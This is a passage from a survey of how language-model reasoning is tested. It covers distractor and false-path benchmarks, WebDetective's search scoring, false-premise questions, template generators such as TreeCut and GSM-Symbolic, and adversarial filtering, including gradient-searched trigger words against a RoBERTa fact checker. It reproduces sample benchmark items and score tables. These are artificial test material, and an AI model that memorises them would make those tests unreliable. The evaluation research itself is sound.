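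Bhuiya and colleagues also tested whether the link between the fake paragraphs mattered. They combined fakes from different false paths, so that no complete path led to a wrong answer. Linked fakes lowered Llama-2-13B's score by 15.2 points and unlinked ones by 7.0. For Mixtral and Llama-2-70B the difference was only 3 to 4 points, and GPT-3.5's score fell slightly more with unlinked fakes. Much of the drop therefore came from plausible but irrelevant paragraphs, whether or not they formed a false path. A low score on this test is stronger evidence that a model overlooks details such as "home" than that it follows a false path step by step.

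### Reasoning models and false paths

Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) introduced the closest successor to this test, a dataset, in *CRiT-QA*. They started from MuSiQue questions and had a language model replace every intermediate and final answer with an invented one, then rewrite the supporting paragraphs to match. This prevents a model from answering from memory. They then added one false path branching off at each step of the question.

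The table gives the share of exact answers as Yun and colleagues made the test harder.

| Text supplied | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original supporting paragraphs | 59.1% | 35.0% |
| Paragraphs with invented facts | 50.9% | 24.8% |
| Invented facts plus false paths | 47.7% | 19.3% |
| No paragraphs | 0% | 0% |

The false paths lowered the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from 2025, by only 3.1 points, less than half the drop from the invented facts. That figure is uncertain, because the paper's main results list the same model at 44.3% on the full test, not 47.7%. Some of the drop from the invented facts could also come from faulty items, because Yun and colleagues report no human check of the rewritten paragraphs.

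Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 40.3% on the full test. Its score fell from 43.5% on two-step questions to 31.1% on four-step ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 44.9% to 40.7%. Longer questions also have more false paths, so the drops could be due to the extra steps, the extra false paths, or both.

Losses were much larger in a second test. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random documents, unrelated chat histories, or misleading text to eleven existing benchmarks, including MuSiQue. A language model wrote the misleading text after being given the question. The table shows MuSiQue scores for four reasoning models and omits the chat-history results.

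| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |

Models trained to reason at length were evidently still vulnerable to distracting text. Random documents barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro, but misleading text lowered its score by 50 points. DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much from random documents as from misleading text. Across the benchmarks, Lee and colleagues also found that models wrote more reasoning and got fewer answers right as the added text became more similar to the question.

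Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 50 points here and 3 points on CRiT-QA, a difference that probably has more to do with the distractors than with the model. CRiT-QA's false paths use relations that differ in meaning from those in the question, which makes them easier to reject. Lee and colleagues wrote their distractors from the question, and their filter was meant to remove text that helped a model. Bhuiya and colleagues had instead looked for text that contradicts the correct answer. If some of the misleading text in *Lost in the Noise* contradicts the correct answer, a model that repeats the false answer has not necessarily reasoned badly.

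Both tests used models from 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them. Developers have also begun to train models on this kind of distractor. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes training data with partial false chains that share names or relations with the real one, so future models may do well on false paths because they were trained on them.

### Finding the step that failed in a search

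A wrong final answer does not show which step went wrong. One way to find out is to read the model's reasoning. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) did this for six models, labelling the errors in their output by hand. Another way is to build the test so that each step leaves a record.

Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Demystifying Deep Search*. Their benchmark, WebDetective, has 200 questions for agents that search a controlled copy of Wikipedia, and it leaves the agent to work out the steps. One question asks who the father of Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer, is. The intended path runs from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband, Graham Cornes. A question in HotpotQA's style would ask for the husband of the stepmother of Kane's brother, which tells the agent what to look up and in what order.

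On the real Wikipedia, an agent could find Graham's name on many pages. WebDetective masks the names along the path, so an agent can discover each person only by visiting the previous person's page. An agent that never opens Chad's page can't find Nicole by searching for her. The record of visited pages therefore shows how far along the path the agent got.

An agent may also know some of the links already. For each page it did not visit, the scorer asks the underlying model to complete a sentence such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". If the agent found or knew every link, the scorer counts it as having enough knowledge. It also accepts other routes when a language model can answer correctly from the pages the agent visited. The scorer can then sort the failures:

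- Failed search: the agent lacks at least one link. The right response is to decline, and answering anyway counts as a guess.
- Failed synthesis: the agent has every link but gives a wrong answer.
- Wrongful refusal: the agent has every link but declines to answer.

Two F1 scores summarise this. The refusal score is high if the agent declines when, and only when, it lacks a link. The synthesis score is high if it answers correctly when it has every link and rarely answers otherwise. An agent could do well on refusal by barely searching and declining everything, so the overall score also depends on how often it had enough knowledge:

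overall score = (refusal F1 + synthesis F1) / 2 × share of questions with enough knowledge

Grok 4 had the highest overall score, 34.7, calculated as (37.6 + 56.2) / 2 × 0.74. The table shows the components of the score for nine of the 25 models, all from 2025.

| Model | Had enough knowledge | Refusal F1 | Synthesis F1 | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 9.4 | 49.4 | 56.0% |
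| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 8.9 | 49.6 | 50.5% |
| Grok 4 | 74.0% | 37.6 | 56.2 | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 28.6 | 48.5 | 44.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.5% | 10.9 | 24.7 | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 72.5% | 6.6 | 24.2 | 21.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.5% | 18.8 | 15.6 | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.0% | 23.6 | 10.7 | 24.0% |
| Doubao 1.6 Flash | 54.5% | 54.0 | 19.5 | 13.5% |

With 200 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the order of the top three means little, but the larger contrasts are informative. Qwen3-235B had enough knowledge about as often as o3-Pro but gave fewer than half as many correct answers, so search was not its main problem, which accuracy alone could not have shown. GPT-5 lacked a link on 42 questions and seldom declined to answer, while Grok 4 was right just as often and declined more appropriately.

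For questions that an agent got wrong despite having enough knowledge, Song and colleagues asked the model again with only the relevant pages it had visited. If the new answer was right, the clutter of the search had probably misled it. If it was still wrong, they classed the error as forgetting, meaning the model had failed to use links it could supply when asked directly. Forgetting was about 10 percentage points more common on average.

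"Forgetting" may be too strong a word. The prompt "Kane Cornes has brother ___" reveals that the brother matters, a hint the original question deliberately omits. A model that can name Chad when prompted this way but never brings him up when answering the original question has failed to discover the path, yet WebDetective counts this as failed synthesis. The knowledge check can also miss knowledge that a model has. By this check, gpt-oss-120b had enough knowledge on 16% of questions, but it answered 24% correctly.

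Some of the paths are also inconclusive. Song and colleagues had a language model confirm that it could answer each question with the full evidence but not with any piece missing. Two researchers then kept only 200 of about 450 questions. Even so, the Cornes path doesn't prove who Kane's father is, because Chad could be a half-brother with a different father. An agent that declined to answer for this reason would lose marks for a wrongful refusal.

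### Checking each step of a four-step question

*Omanic* supplies the intermediate answers with each question. To build it, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) extended two-step MuSiQue questions to four steps, including at least one mathematical step. Ten students then checked and corrected the questions, keeping 967 of 1,172. Models get no documents, so they answer from memory, choosing from four options.

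One question asks which political party, in the home country of the author of *Candida*, dates from a certain number of years before 1968. The number is how many three-person committees seven people can form. The recorded steps are:

1. Who wrote *Candida*? Bernard Shaw.
2. What was Shaw's country of citizenship? Ireland.
3. How many three-person committees can seven candidates form? 35.
4. Which Irish party dates from 35 years before 1968? Fine Gael.

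The example also has a shortcut. All four options are Irish parties, so a model can skip the first two steps and use only the number 35 and the parties' founding dates. Asking the model the sub-questions would not reveal the shortcut, since it may well know who wrote *Candida* without having used that fact to reach its answer.

The table compares accuracy when models answered immediately and when they first wrote out their reasoning. Guessing would score 25%.

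| Model | Immediate answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.4% | 77.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.0% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 67.2% | 75.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.9% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 49.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 70.8% |

The abstract gives 73.1% as the best score, but the fuller results in the appendix include several higher ones.

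Gu and colleagues used the recorded steps to separate missing facts from failures to combine them. When models could answer all four sub-questions separately, they got only about 60% of the full questions right if they had to answer immediately. Writing out the reasoning helped them combine the facts, adding 21.9 points. It added nothing when models got three of the four sub-questions wrong, so it did not make up for missing facts.

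The step records also show where errors occur. Gu and colleagues asked each sub-question twice, once with the correct answers to the earlier steps and once with the model's own. When the model answered immediately, its error rate on the fourth and last step was 28.3% with correct earlier answers and 33.0% with its own. Most errors on that step therefore occurred because the step itself was hard. Inherited mistakes added only 4.7 points, although Gu and colleagues describe the result as errors growing along the chain.

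### When the last step has no answer

A multi-hop question can also contain a false premise that a model can discover only by working through the steps. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) collected 700 such questions in *MultiHoax*. One asks which Iranian wrestler won gold in the men's freestyle 125 kg class at the first Olympics where Zahra Nemati carried the flag. The first step identifies the 2016 Games in Rio de Janeiro. The second has no answer, because no Iranian won that class in Rio. The options are "I do not know" and three real Iranian wrestlers, including Hassan Yazdani, who did win gold in Rio, but at 74 kg.

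A language model drafted the questions from Wikipedia pages about seven countries. One reviewer selected and edited them, and a second checked that each contained something false. The scoring has two stages. A model must first choose "I do not know" and then say whether it lacked the knowledge or thought the question contained false information.

| Model | Chose "I do not know" | Then identified a false premise |
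|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro (experimental) | 29% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 5% | 6% |

The second column appears to be a share of the "I do not know" replies, since GPT-4o's figure is higher there than in the first column. If so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected the false premise in only about 11% of all questions and GPT-4o in about 6%. Shafiei and colleagues tested the six models in February 2025, and none was a reasoning model.

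The multiple-choice format may have lowered the scores, because "I do not know" is an odd reply from a model that has detected the error in the question, and no option states that nobody won. But asking for a short written answer and explanation gave similar results, with Claude still at 46% and GPT-4o at 20%. Some items also penalise a reasonable reading. One asks which assassinated president saw a lot of combat as a volunteer in the Black Hawk War. Abraham Lincoln volunteered but never fought, and a helpful person might still answer "Lincoln" and correct the detail.

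MultiHoax can't show whether the extra step makes a false premise harder to notice, because it has no answerable or single-step versions of its questions. A model that picks Yazdani may have followed both steps and overlooked the weight class, or it may never have learned his weight class. Changing "125 kg" to "74 kg" would make Yazdani the correct answer to the wrestling question. Asking directly who won the 125 kg class for Iran in 2016 would remove the first step but keep the false premise. A model that rejects the direct question and answers the 74 kg version correctly has the facts it needs. If it still names a winner in the original 125 kg question, it fails only when it has to reach the false premise through another step.

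## Generating test items from rules and templates

Atanasova and colleagues used a parser to delete phrases, then needed three people per item to decide whether the remaining text still settled the claim. A program that generates the whole problem from rules can avoid that step, because the same rules determine the answer. The label is then correct by construction, but only for what the rules represent.

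### Cutting a tree of prices

Ouyang (2025), in *TreeCut*, generates shopping problems this way. The program gives each food a hidden price between 5 and 15 dollars and arranges the foods in a tree. It then turns every link into a sentence. A link from the root states a price, and any other link relates the prices of two foods. One example asks for the price of a BLT sandwich:

```
root
└─ burger: costs $14
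   ├─ scrambled egg: 3 eggs = 2 burgers − $4
   │  └─ BLT sandwich: 1 BLT = 3 eggs − $13
   └─ pie: 3 pies = 3 burgers − $12
```

The solution follows the path from the root to the sandwich. Three eggs cost 2 × $14 − $4 = $24, so one egg costs $8, and the sandwich costs 3 × $8 − $13 = $11.

The program makes the problem unanswerable by removing the sentence that links eggs to burgers. If an egg costs $8, the sandwich still costs $11, but if an egg costs $9, the sandwich costs $14. Both pairs of prices fit every remaining sentence, so the question no longer has a single answer. In any tree of this kind, a cut on the path leaves the severed part with one more unknown price than it has equations, so nobody has to read the item to check its label.

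Ouyang generated 100 problems for each setting and told the models to answer "unknown" if the conditions were insufficient. The table shows how often two models failed to notice that conditions were insufficient, and how often they solved the complete versions.

| Steps to the answer | GPT-4o missed the gap | GPT-4o solved complete version | o3-mini missed the gap | o3-mini solved complete version |
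|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 99% | 42% | 100% |
| 4 | 19% | 94% | 23% | 100% |
| 6 | 45% | 85% | 18% | 100% |
| 8 | 61% | 84% | 23% | 100% |

The complete versions show that weak arithmetic explains little of this. The position of the gap also mattered. On eight-step problems, GPT-4o missed more than 60% of gaps near the middle of the path but fewer than half of those closest to either end.

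The reasoning model o3-mini did worst on the shortest problems, which listed dishes from different restaurants. It treated a dish as having the same price everywhere. Ouyang read 20 of its failures on two-step problems and found this mistake in all of them. In one, the model priced a pizza this way and then gave the price of a lasagna as $11, although the problem stated that the other restaurant's lasagna cost $6.

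### Choosing what to ask

A model passes TreeCut by replying "unknown". *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests whether it can also identify the missing fact. Each problem lacks one value that would make it solvable, and the model picks a question to ask from a list. In the sandwich problem, the right question would be the price of an egg. Asking about burgers or pies would not help, since the text already determines those prices.

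QuestBench covers logic, planning and school maths. The logic problems give rules about a person, for example that anyone jittery and strange is stubborn, and ask whether some other property holds. A program searches backwards from that property for two sets of facts that differ in only one fact, with one set making the property true and the other making it false. It removes that fact and checks that the answer can no longer be determined. The planning problems ask for the shortest way to rearrange a stack of blocks when the position of one block is uncertain. For the maths problems, 21 annotators translated word problems into equations and removed a value, so the maths labels depend partly on human judgement.

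| Solver | Logic | Planning | Maths as equations | Maths in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Search program, up to 10 levels | 99.8% | 93.9% | 100% | 100% |

These models date from early 2025 or before. Inability to solve the problems does not fully explain their low logic scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved at least one completed version of each of the 1,150 logic problems, but chose the right question for only 37.4% of them. Solving one version is a lenient standard, because the answers are true or false and a problem can have several completed versions.

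Li and colleagues also measured how many guesses each problem would take on average. If a problem has *n* variables and any one of *s* of them would settle it, guessing without repeating takes an average of (*n* + 1) / (*s* + 1) tries. On planning problems, o1-preview's accuracy fell as this average rose but hardly changed with the number of variables alone. The model may have been guessing, or checking the options one by one.

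In another experiment, the models could solve a problem or say "not sure". Of the planning problems, 41.8% lacked a necessary fact, but GPT-4o said "not sure" on 0.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 4.6%. Across all subjects, the ability to notice that a fact was missing correlated only weakly with the ability to name it.

### GSM-Symbolic and its irrelevant clauses

A program can also start from existing questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and added conditions such as requiring a whole-number answer. The researchers filled each template 50 times to make 5,000 questions. They read ten samples from each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had solved. A model that had memorised the published problems should do worse on the new versions.

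GSM-Symbolic also includes harder versions of its problems, with added clauses that require more steps, such as a discount on phone bills above $10. Another variant, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that should not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

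| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. They pointed to the drops in scores and to how much each model's score varied among the 50 sets of 100 questions. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart.

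The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that this variation is to be expected. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *p*, chance alone gives its score on 100 questions a standard deviation of 10 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) percentage points. For Gemma 2 9B, with *p* = 0.791, that is about 4.1 points. The reported standard deviation is 3.0 points, which is less than this simple statistical model predicts.

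The critique also found that new questions could be harder because of the numbers they use. One original problem is about 62 toys, but its template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it cannot reproduce the original. With numbers closer to the original, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right an estimated 86.6% of the time, compared with 82.1% for the template's numbers. This difference of 4.5 points is about three-quarters of the model's overall drop of 5.9 points, though the estimate covers only one template. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was 0.8 points.

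Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that most of the drops were statistically significant, but their test treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact, although that score is also subject to chance. They acknowledge that the drops would not be significant under their critics' assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight models' performance changed significantly. The new questions contained larger numbers, and after adjusting for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. When the models wrote short programs to do the arithmetic, only Phi-3.5-mini still had a significant drop, and it was barely significant.

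That doesn't prove the other twelve models were unaffected, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop. Nearly all the models lost points, but that is only weak evidence that they were affected, because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those questions had easier numbers, every model would have scored higher on them.

The largest drop, from 50.0% to 25.6% for the base version of Gemma 7B, is probably a mistake in the results table. The base version's score on the new questions and its standard deviation are both identical to those of the instruction-tuned version, and Długosz and colleagues found no significant change for the base version.

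### Was the extra clause irrelevant?

The statistical objections concern the changed numbers, but the drops on GSM-NoOp are too large to be due to chance. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) attributes these drops to ambiguity. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, so the new test used 945 replacement questions with clauses written by Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy on these as models had lost on the originals in 2024.

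GPT-5.5 then screened the clauses and kept only the 117 it classified as irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a clause stating that some of a basketball player's three-point baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers. On the remaining questions, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and no loss was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same when Claude Opus 4.6 made its own selection, which kept 36% of the clauses.

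Ambiguous clauses therefore explain much of the drop in the new test, and probably some of the drop in the original. But the filter may also have removed clauses that were tempting to use, yet clearly irrelevant. In one clause that passed, four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls, which is easier to ignore than a remark about small kiwis. Small kiwis still count as kiwis, so 185 is a wrong answer even if the remark makes it tempting.

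The template is enough to compute that Oliver has 190 kiwis, but determining how a reasonable reader would interpret the extra clause requires a human baseline.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* by Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) uses a template that gives Alice some brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. Alice never has more than seven brothers or seven sisters, so large numbers cannot explain failures on these problems.

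GPT-4 answered four versions with different numbers, each at least 30 times per prompt. It was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. With that many runs, the difference is far too large to be chance.

Three control questions about the same family ask how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The last has the same answer as the main question. Models answered the controls reliably, so they could parse the sentences and add the numbers. Reasoning models, including o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on the main problems, but their accuracy still varied widely between versions.

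An auditor should pick numbers for which the wrong rules a model is likely to use all give wrong answers. Suppose an item says that Alice has three brothers and two sisters, and asks how many sisters each brother has. The right answer is 3, because Alice is also their sister, but a model that repeats the number of brothers also gets 3.

### Longer tasks and easier puzzles

Other generators keep the rules simple and increase the amount of work. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, generated four kinds of task:

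- counting letters or words in a paragraph
- evaluating or negating logical formulas
- solving word problems about people who trade and eat apples
- planning a trip through a given number of cities within a budget

Each type of problem has settings for its size, such as the number of words to count or the depth of the formula. In one setting, models had to count six different words in paragraphs of at least 150 words. With five attempts per problem, o1 succeeded on 95% of the problems, DeepSeek-R1 on 35% and GPT-4o on 30%. Each of these results comes from only 20 problems. When the texts had at least 2,000 words and there were three or more words to count, o1 fell below 40%.

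A model that has the skill can still show a drop like this because errors compound with every step, as in the calculation behind MuSiQue. A model that is 99% accurate per step completes 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. Malek and colleagues list accumulated errors as one cause of failure, along with overlooking details in long texts and guessing instead of doing the full calculation.

They also edited 97 well-known puzzles by hand to make them trivial. In one, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon. The models did well on the originals but poorly on the easy versions, where they often repeated reasoning from the originals.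 Every model did better when the same easy problem had a new setting, such as football fans switching teams. Because the logic stayed the same, this is good evidence that memory of the famous puzzle caused some of the errors.

### Turning answer options into logical combinations

A program can also make an existing multiple-choice question harder without rewriting its content. LogiHard, a method from *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment* by Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026), turns the four answer options into statements I to IV and uses combinations of them as the new options. Suppose the original answer was II. Then "II or III is correct" and "neither I nor IV is correct" are both true, while "I or III is correct" is false. The model must select every true combination. The program computes the labels from the original answer, so any error in that answer carries over.

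Liu and colleagues converted 539 questions from exams such as the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. GPT-5.4 scored 57% on ordinary hard questions and 32% on converted ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57% to 27%, and Qwen3.6-plus from 52% to 5%. Thirty graduate-level volunteers scored 84.0% on the original form of 30 questions and 79.5% on the converted form.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because the volunteers answered the same questions in both forms, while the models' ordinary and converted questions came from separate pools. The test was also adaptive, so each question depended on the model's earlier answers, and different models answered different questions.

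Much of the difficulty seems to come from having to find every correct option. Accuracy was 31.2% when one option was correct and 12.4% when two or more were. In 58.3% of replies to converted questions, the model stopped after one or two correct options even though it had identified others in its written reasoning. Errors also compound. A model that judges each option correctly 90% of the time gets all six right only 53% of the time, if its errors are independent. Asking about each combination separately would show whether a model can handle "or" and "neither" when it doesn't have to list every correct option.

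Liu and colleagues also present the conversion as a defence against memorised answers. It prevents a model from just repeating "II", but a model that has memorised that answer can still work out which combinations are true without reading the original problem.

### Choosing the settings of a generator

A fixed set of questions lets researchers compare models on identical items, but developers may train on it, deliberately or not. Nezhurina and colleagues found signs of this when they compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on older and newer versions of the Alice problems. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on such problems, and its performance rose from zero to strong across the variations. Generating new instances from a template protects against memorised answers, but a model can still learn the template. A model trained on TreeCut problems could learn to check whether a chain of sentences leads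 back to a stated price, yet still fail to detect missing information in ordinary prose.

An auditor can combine the two approaches by generating a new set for each round of testing and giving it to every model. The generator also needs checking, because one faulty rule can spoil thousands of items. Malek and colleagues mention another 2025 test with adjustable puzzles, in which critics found unsolvable problems.

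Difficulty settings can show where a model starts to fail, but they often change several things at once. A deeper TreeCut problem, for example, has more steps and more text. Each problem with missing information has a matching complete version at the same depth. If a model solves the complete version but doesn't notice what is missing from the other, length alone doesn't explain the failure.

The wording of generated questions can itself cause errors. TreeCut sometimes defines the price of a sandwich in terms of the price of scrambled eggs, which few people would do. It can also attach a restaurant to every dish, which raised GPT-4o's error rate. In one case, GPT-4o confused the fruit tarts of two restaurants and used the wrong one to derive a price. TreeCut counts this as a failure to notice missing information, although the model actually failed to keep similar names apart. QuestBench allows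 a partial check on the effect of wording because it presents its maths problems both as equations and in words. Most models did better on the equations, but the two sets of questions differed in size, so the gap is only a rough measure of that effect.

Arithmetic is easier to control. TreeCut keeps its prices small, and a model can write a program to do the calculation, as in the rerun of GSM-Symbolic. But writing a program is a separate skill, and some models may fail at that instead.

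## Generating test items with models and automated search

A template produces only the kinds of problem its author thought of. To get more variety, researchers have used models to help make test items. Some search for text that changes a model's answer, some filter a large pool down to the items a model gets wrong, and some have a language model write questions and revise them after seeing the results. These methods often need a separate way to establish the correct answer, which a template's rules provide.

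### Searching for words that change a verdict

In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) attacked a RoBERTa fact checker trained on FEVER. They searched for universal triggers, single words that change the model's verdict on many claims when added to the start of each one.

Testing every word on every claim would take too long, so they estimated each word's effect. A network represents a word as a list of numbers, its embedding. The search starts with the trigger "a" and a wrong verdict to aim for, such as "refuted" for claims that the evidence supports. It calculates how small changes to the trigger's embedding would affect the loss, which is low when the model is confident in that wrong verdict. It then looks for the word *w* with the lowest value of

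(e_w − e_a) · ∇L

where e_w and e_a are the embeddings of the new word and the current trigger, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss, averaged over many claims. The lower the value, the more the word should push the model towards the wrong verdict.

The triggers meant to turn "supported" into "refuted" lowered the model's F1 on supported claims from 93.8 to an average of 6.0. But 8 of the 18 strongest triggers across all the verdicts were negation words such as "nothing", "nobody" and "nowhere". A negation in front of a true claim can make it false, and then "refuted" is the correct verdict. In other cases the result is not a sentence. The search rewards any change of verdict, and changing the claim's meaning is an easy way to get one.

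Atanasova and colleagues therefore added a second term to the search, which favoured words that kept the altered claim close in meaning to the original, as scored by a sentence-similarity model. The abstract describes an entailment term, but the experiments used similarity in the search and applied entailment later, as a filter. With the similarity term, only one of the 18 strongest triggers was a negation, and F1 on the supported claims fell only to 70.2. Much of the original attack's strength had probably come from changing the correct answer. Similarity is a rough guide to truth, though, since the original triggers had lowered the average similarity score of these claims only from 5.1 to 4.3, on a scale that nominally runs from 0 to 5.

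The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write claims in proper sentences. Each training example listed five words, then the evidence, then the real claim. Only one of the five words came from the claim, so GPT-2 learned to pick a word that fitted. They then gave it five triggers and a piece of evidence. They kept a claim only if it contained a trigger and if an entailment classifier trained on SNLI gave it the intended verdict. GPT-2 used the trigger "major" to write "Cyprus is a major tourist destination" from a sentence calling Cyprus a major tourist destination in the Mediterranean. The fact checker got this simple claim wrong.

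The fact checker's macro F1 was 86.6 on ordinary claims. It fell to 53.4 on 156 claims written with the original triggers and to 63.5 on 156 written with the triggers chosen for similarity.

The labels were less successful, as the intended verdicts scored a macro F1 of only 58.9 against the verdicts of people who checked the claims. Each set should have had 52 claims per verdict, but one has 85 claims listed as "not enough information" and the other has 28 listed as refuted. The researchers therefore seem to have scored the fact checker against the human labels. Their program wrote mostly readable claims, though some were strange, such as "Uganda is against the African Great Lakes region", which counts as refuted. People still had to supply the correct verdicts.

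RoBERTa and GPT-2 are long out of date, and a current language model could write better claims without special training. The problem with the search would remain, because any search that rewards only wrong answers will favour edits that change the correct answer.

### Replacing the endings a classifier can detect

*SWAG* (2018) introduced adversarial filtering to remove giveaway cues from a dataset of 113,000 multiple-choice questions. A model reads a video caption and picks what happens next from four endings. The right ending is the video's real next caption, and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, describe the procedure:

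1. A language model writes many more wrong endings than the dataset needs.
2. A program splits the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
3. Classifiers learn from the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the test part, the program replaces the generated endings that the classifiers detected easily.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the classifiers' accuracy settles.
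6. People remove generated endings that seem realistic.

The filter can remove only the cues its classifiers detect. SWAG's classifiers were simple, and BERT soon scored over 86% on the dataset, compared with 88% for people. Zellers and colleagues found that BERT still scored 74.8% without the caption, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending, compared with 25% for guessing. BERT had mostly learned to recognise the style of machine-written text.

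HellaSwag used a better generator, GPT, and made BERT the classifier. It also added passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. BERT scored 47.3% on the new dataset and people scored 95.6%.

After filtering, people answered only 60% of the video questions correctly, probably because many of the remaining wrong endings were plausible. Workers then marked realistic wrong endings for replacement over several rounds. The researchers kept the questions on which workers agreed most, and human accuracy reached 94%.

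Newer models have found cues that BERT missed. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine all 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set. It found utterly implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of them, including advice to use "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". It also reported more than one correct ending in 8.0% and a wrong answer key in 1.1%. The implausible endings were partly intended, since people had to be able to reject them, but later models can reject them too, often without reading the question. When Chizhov and colleagues removed the context or replaced it with filler text, about 68% of the models' predictions stayed the same.

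### Removing predictable items with AFLite

Adversarial filtering in SWAG's style needs a supply of spare endings. AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced, only deletes items, so it works on datasets that already exist. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI. They trained RoBERTa on a tenth of the data, set that tenth aside, and used the trained network to turn every other item into a list of numbers. The rest is a loop:

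1. Split the items at random 64 times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on 50,000 items and test it on the others.
2. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its test predictions that were correct.
3. Remove the 10,000 items with the highest scores, as long as they all score at least 0.75.
4. Repeat until fewer than 10,000 items reach that score.

Filtering reduced the training data from 550,000 items to 92,000. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original dataset and 62.6% on the filtered one. When trained on 92,000 randomly chosen items, it still scored 88.3% on the original test, so less training data explains little of the drop. The filter removed some known shortcuts, since a version of RoBERTa that never saw the premise fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. But human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%.

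### Valid items lost and bad labels kept

A predictable item may contain a shortcut, or it may just be easy. In one item that AFLite removed, the premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the other sentence is "A man smiles." This item is a fair test of entailment, and a model that failed it would have a serious fault. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove genuinely easy items.

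*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argues that filtering can remove whole skills from a test because the filtering model already has them. If that model handles negation well, for example, few items with negation may survive, and a later model that handles negation badly would lose few marks for it. Filtering can also change the balance of answers. The filtered SNLI has many more items labelled neutral than contradiction.

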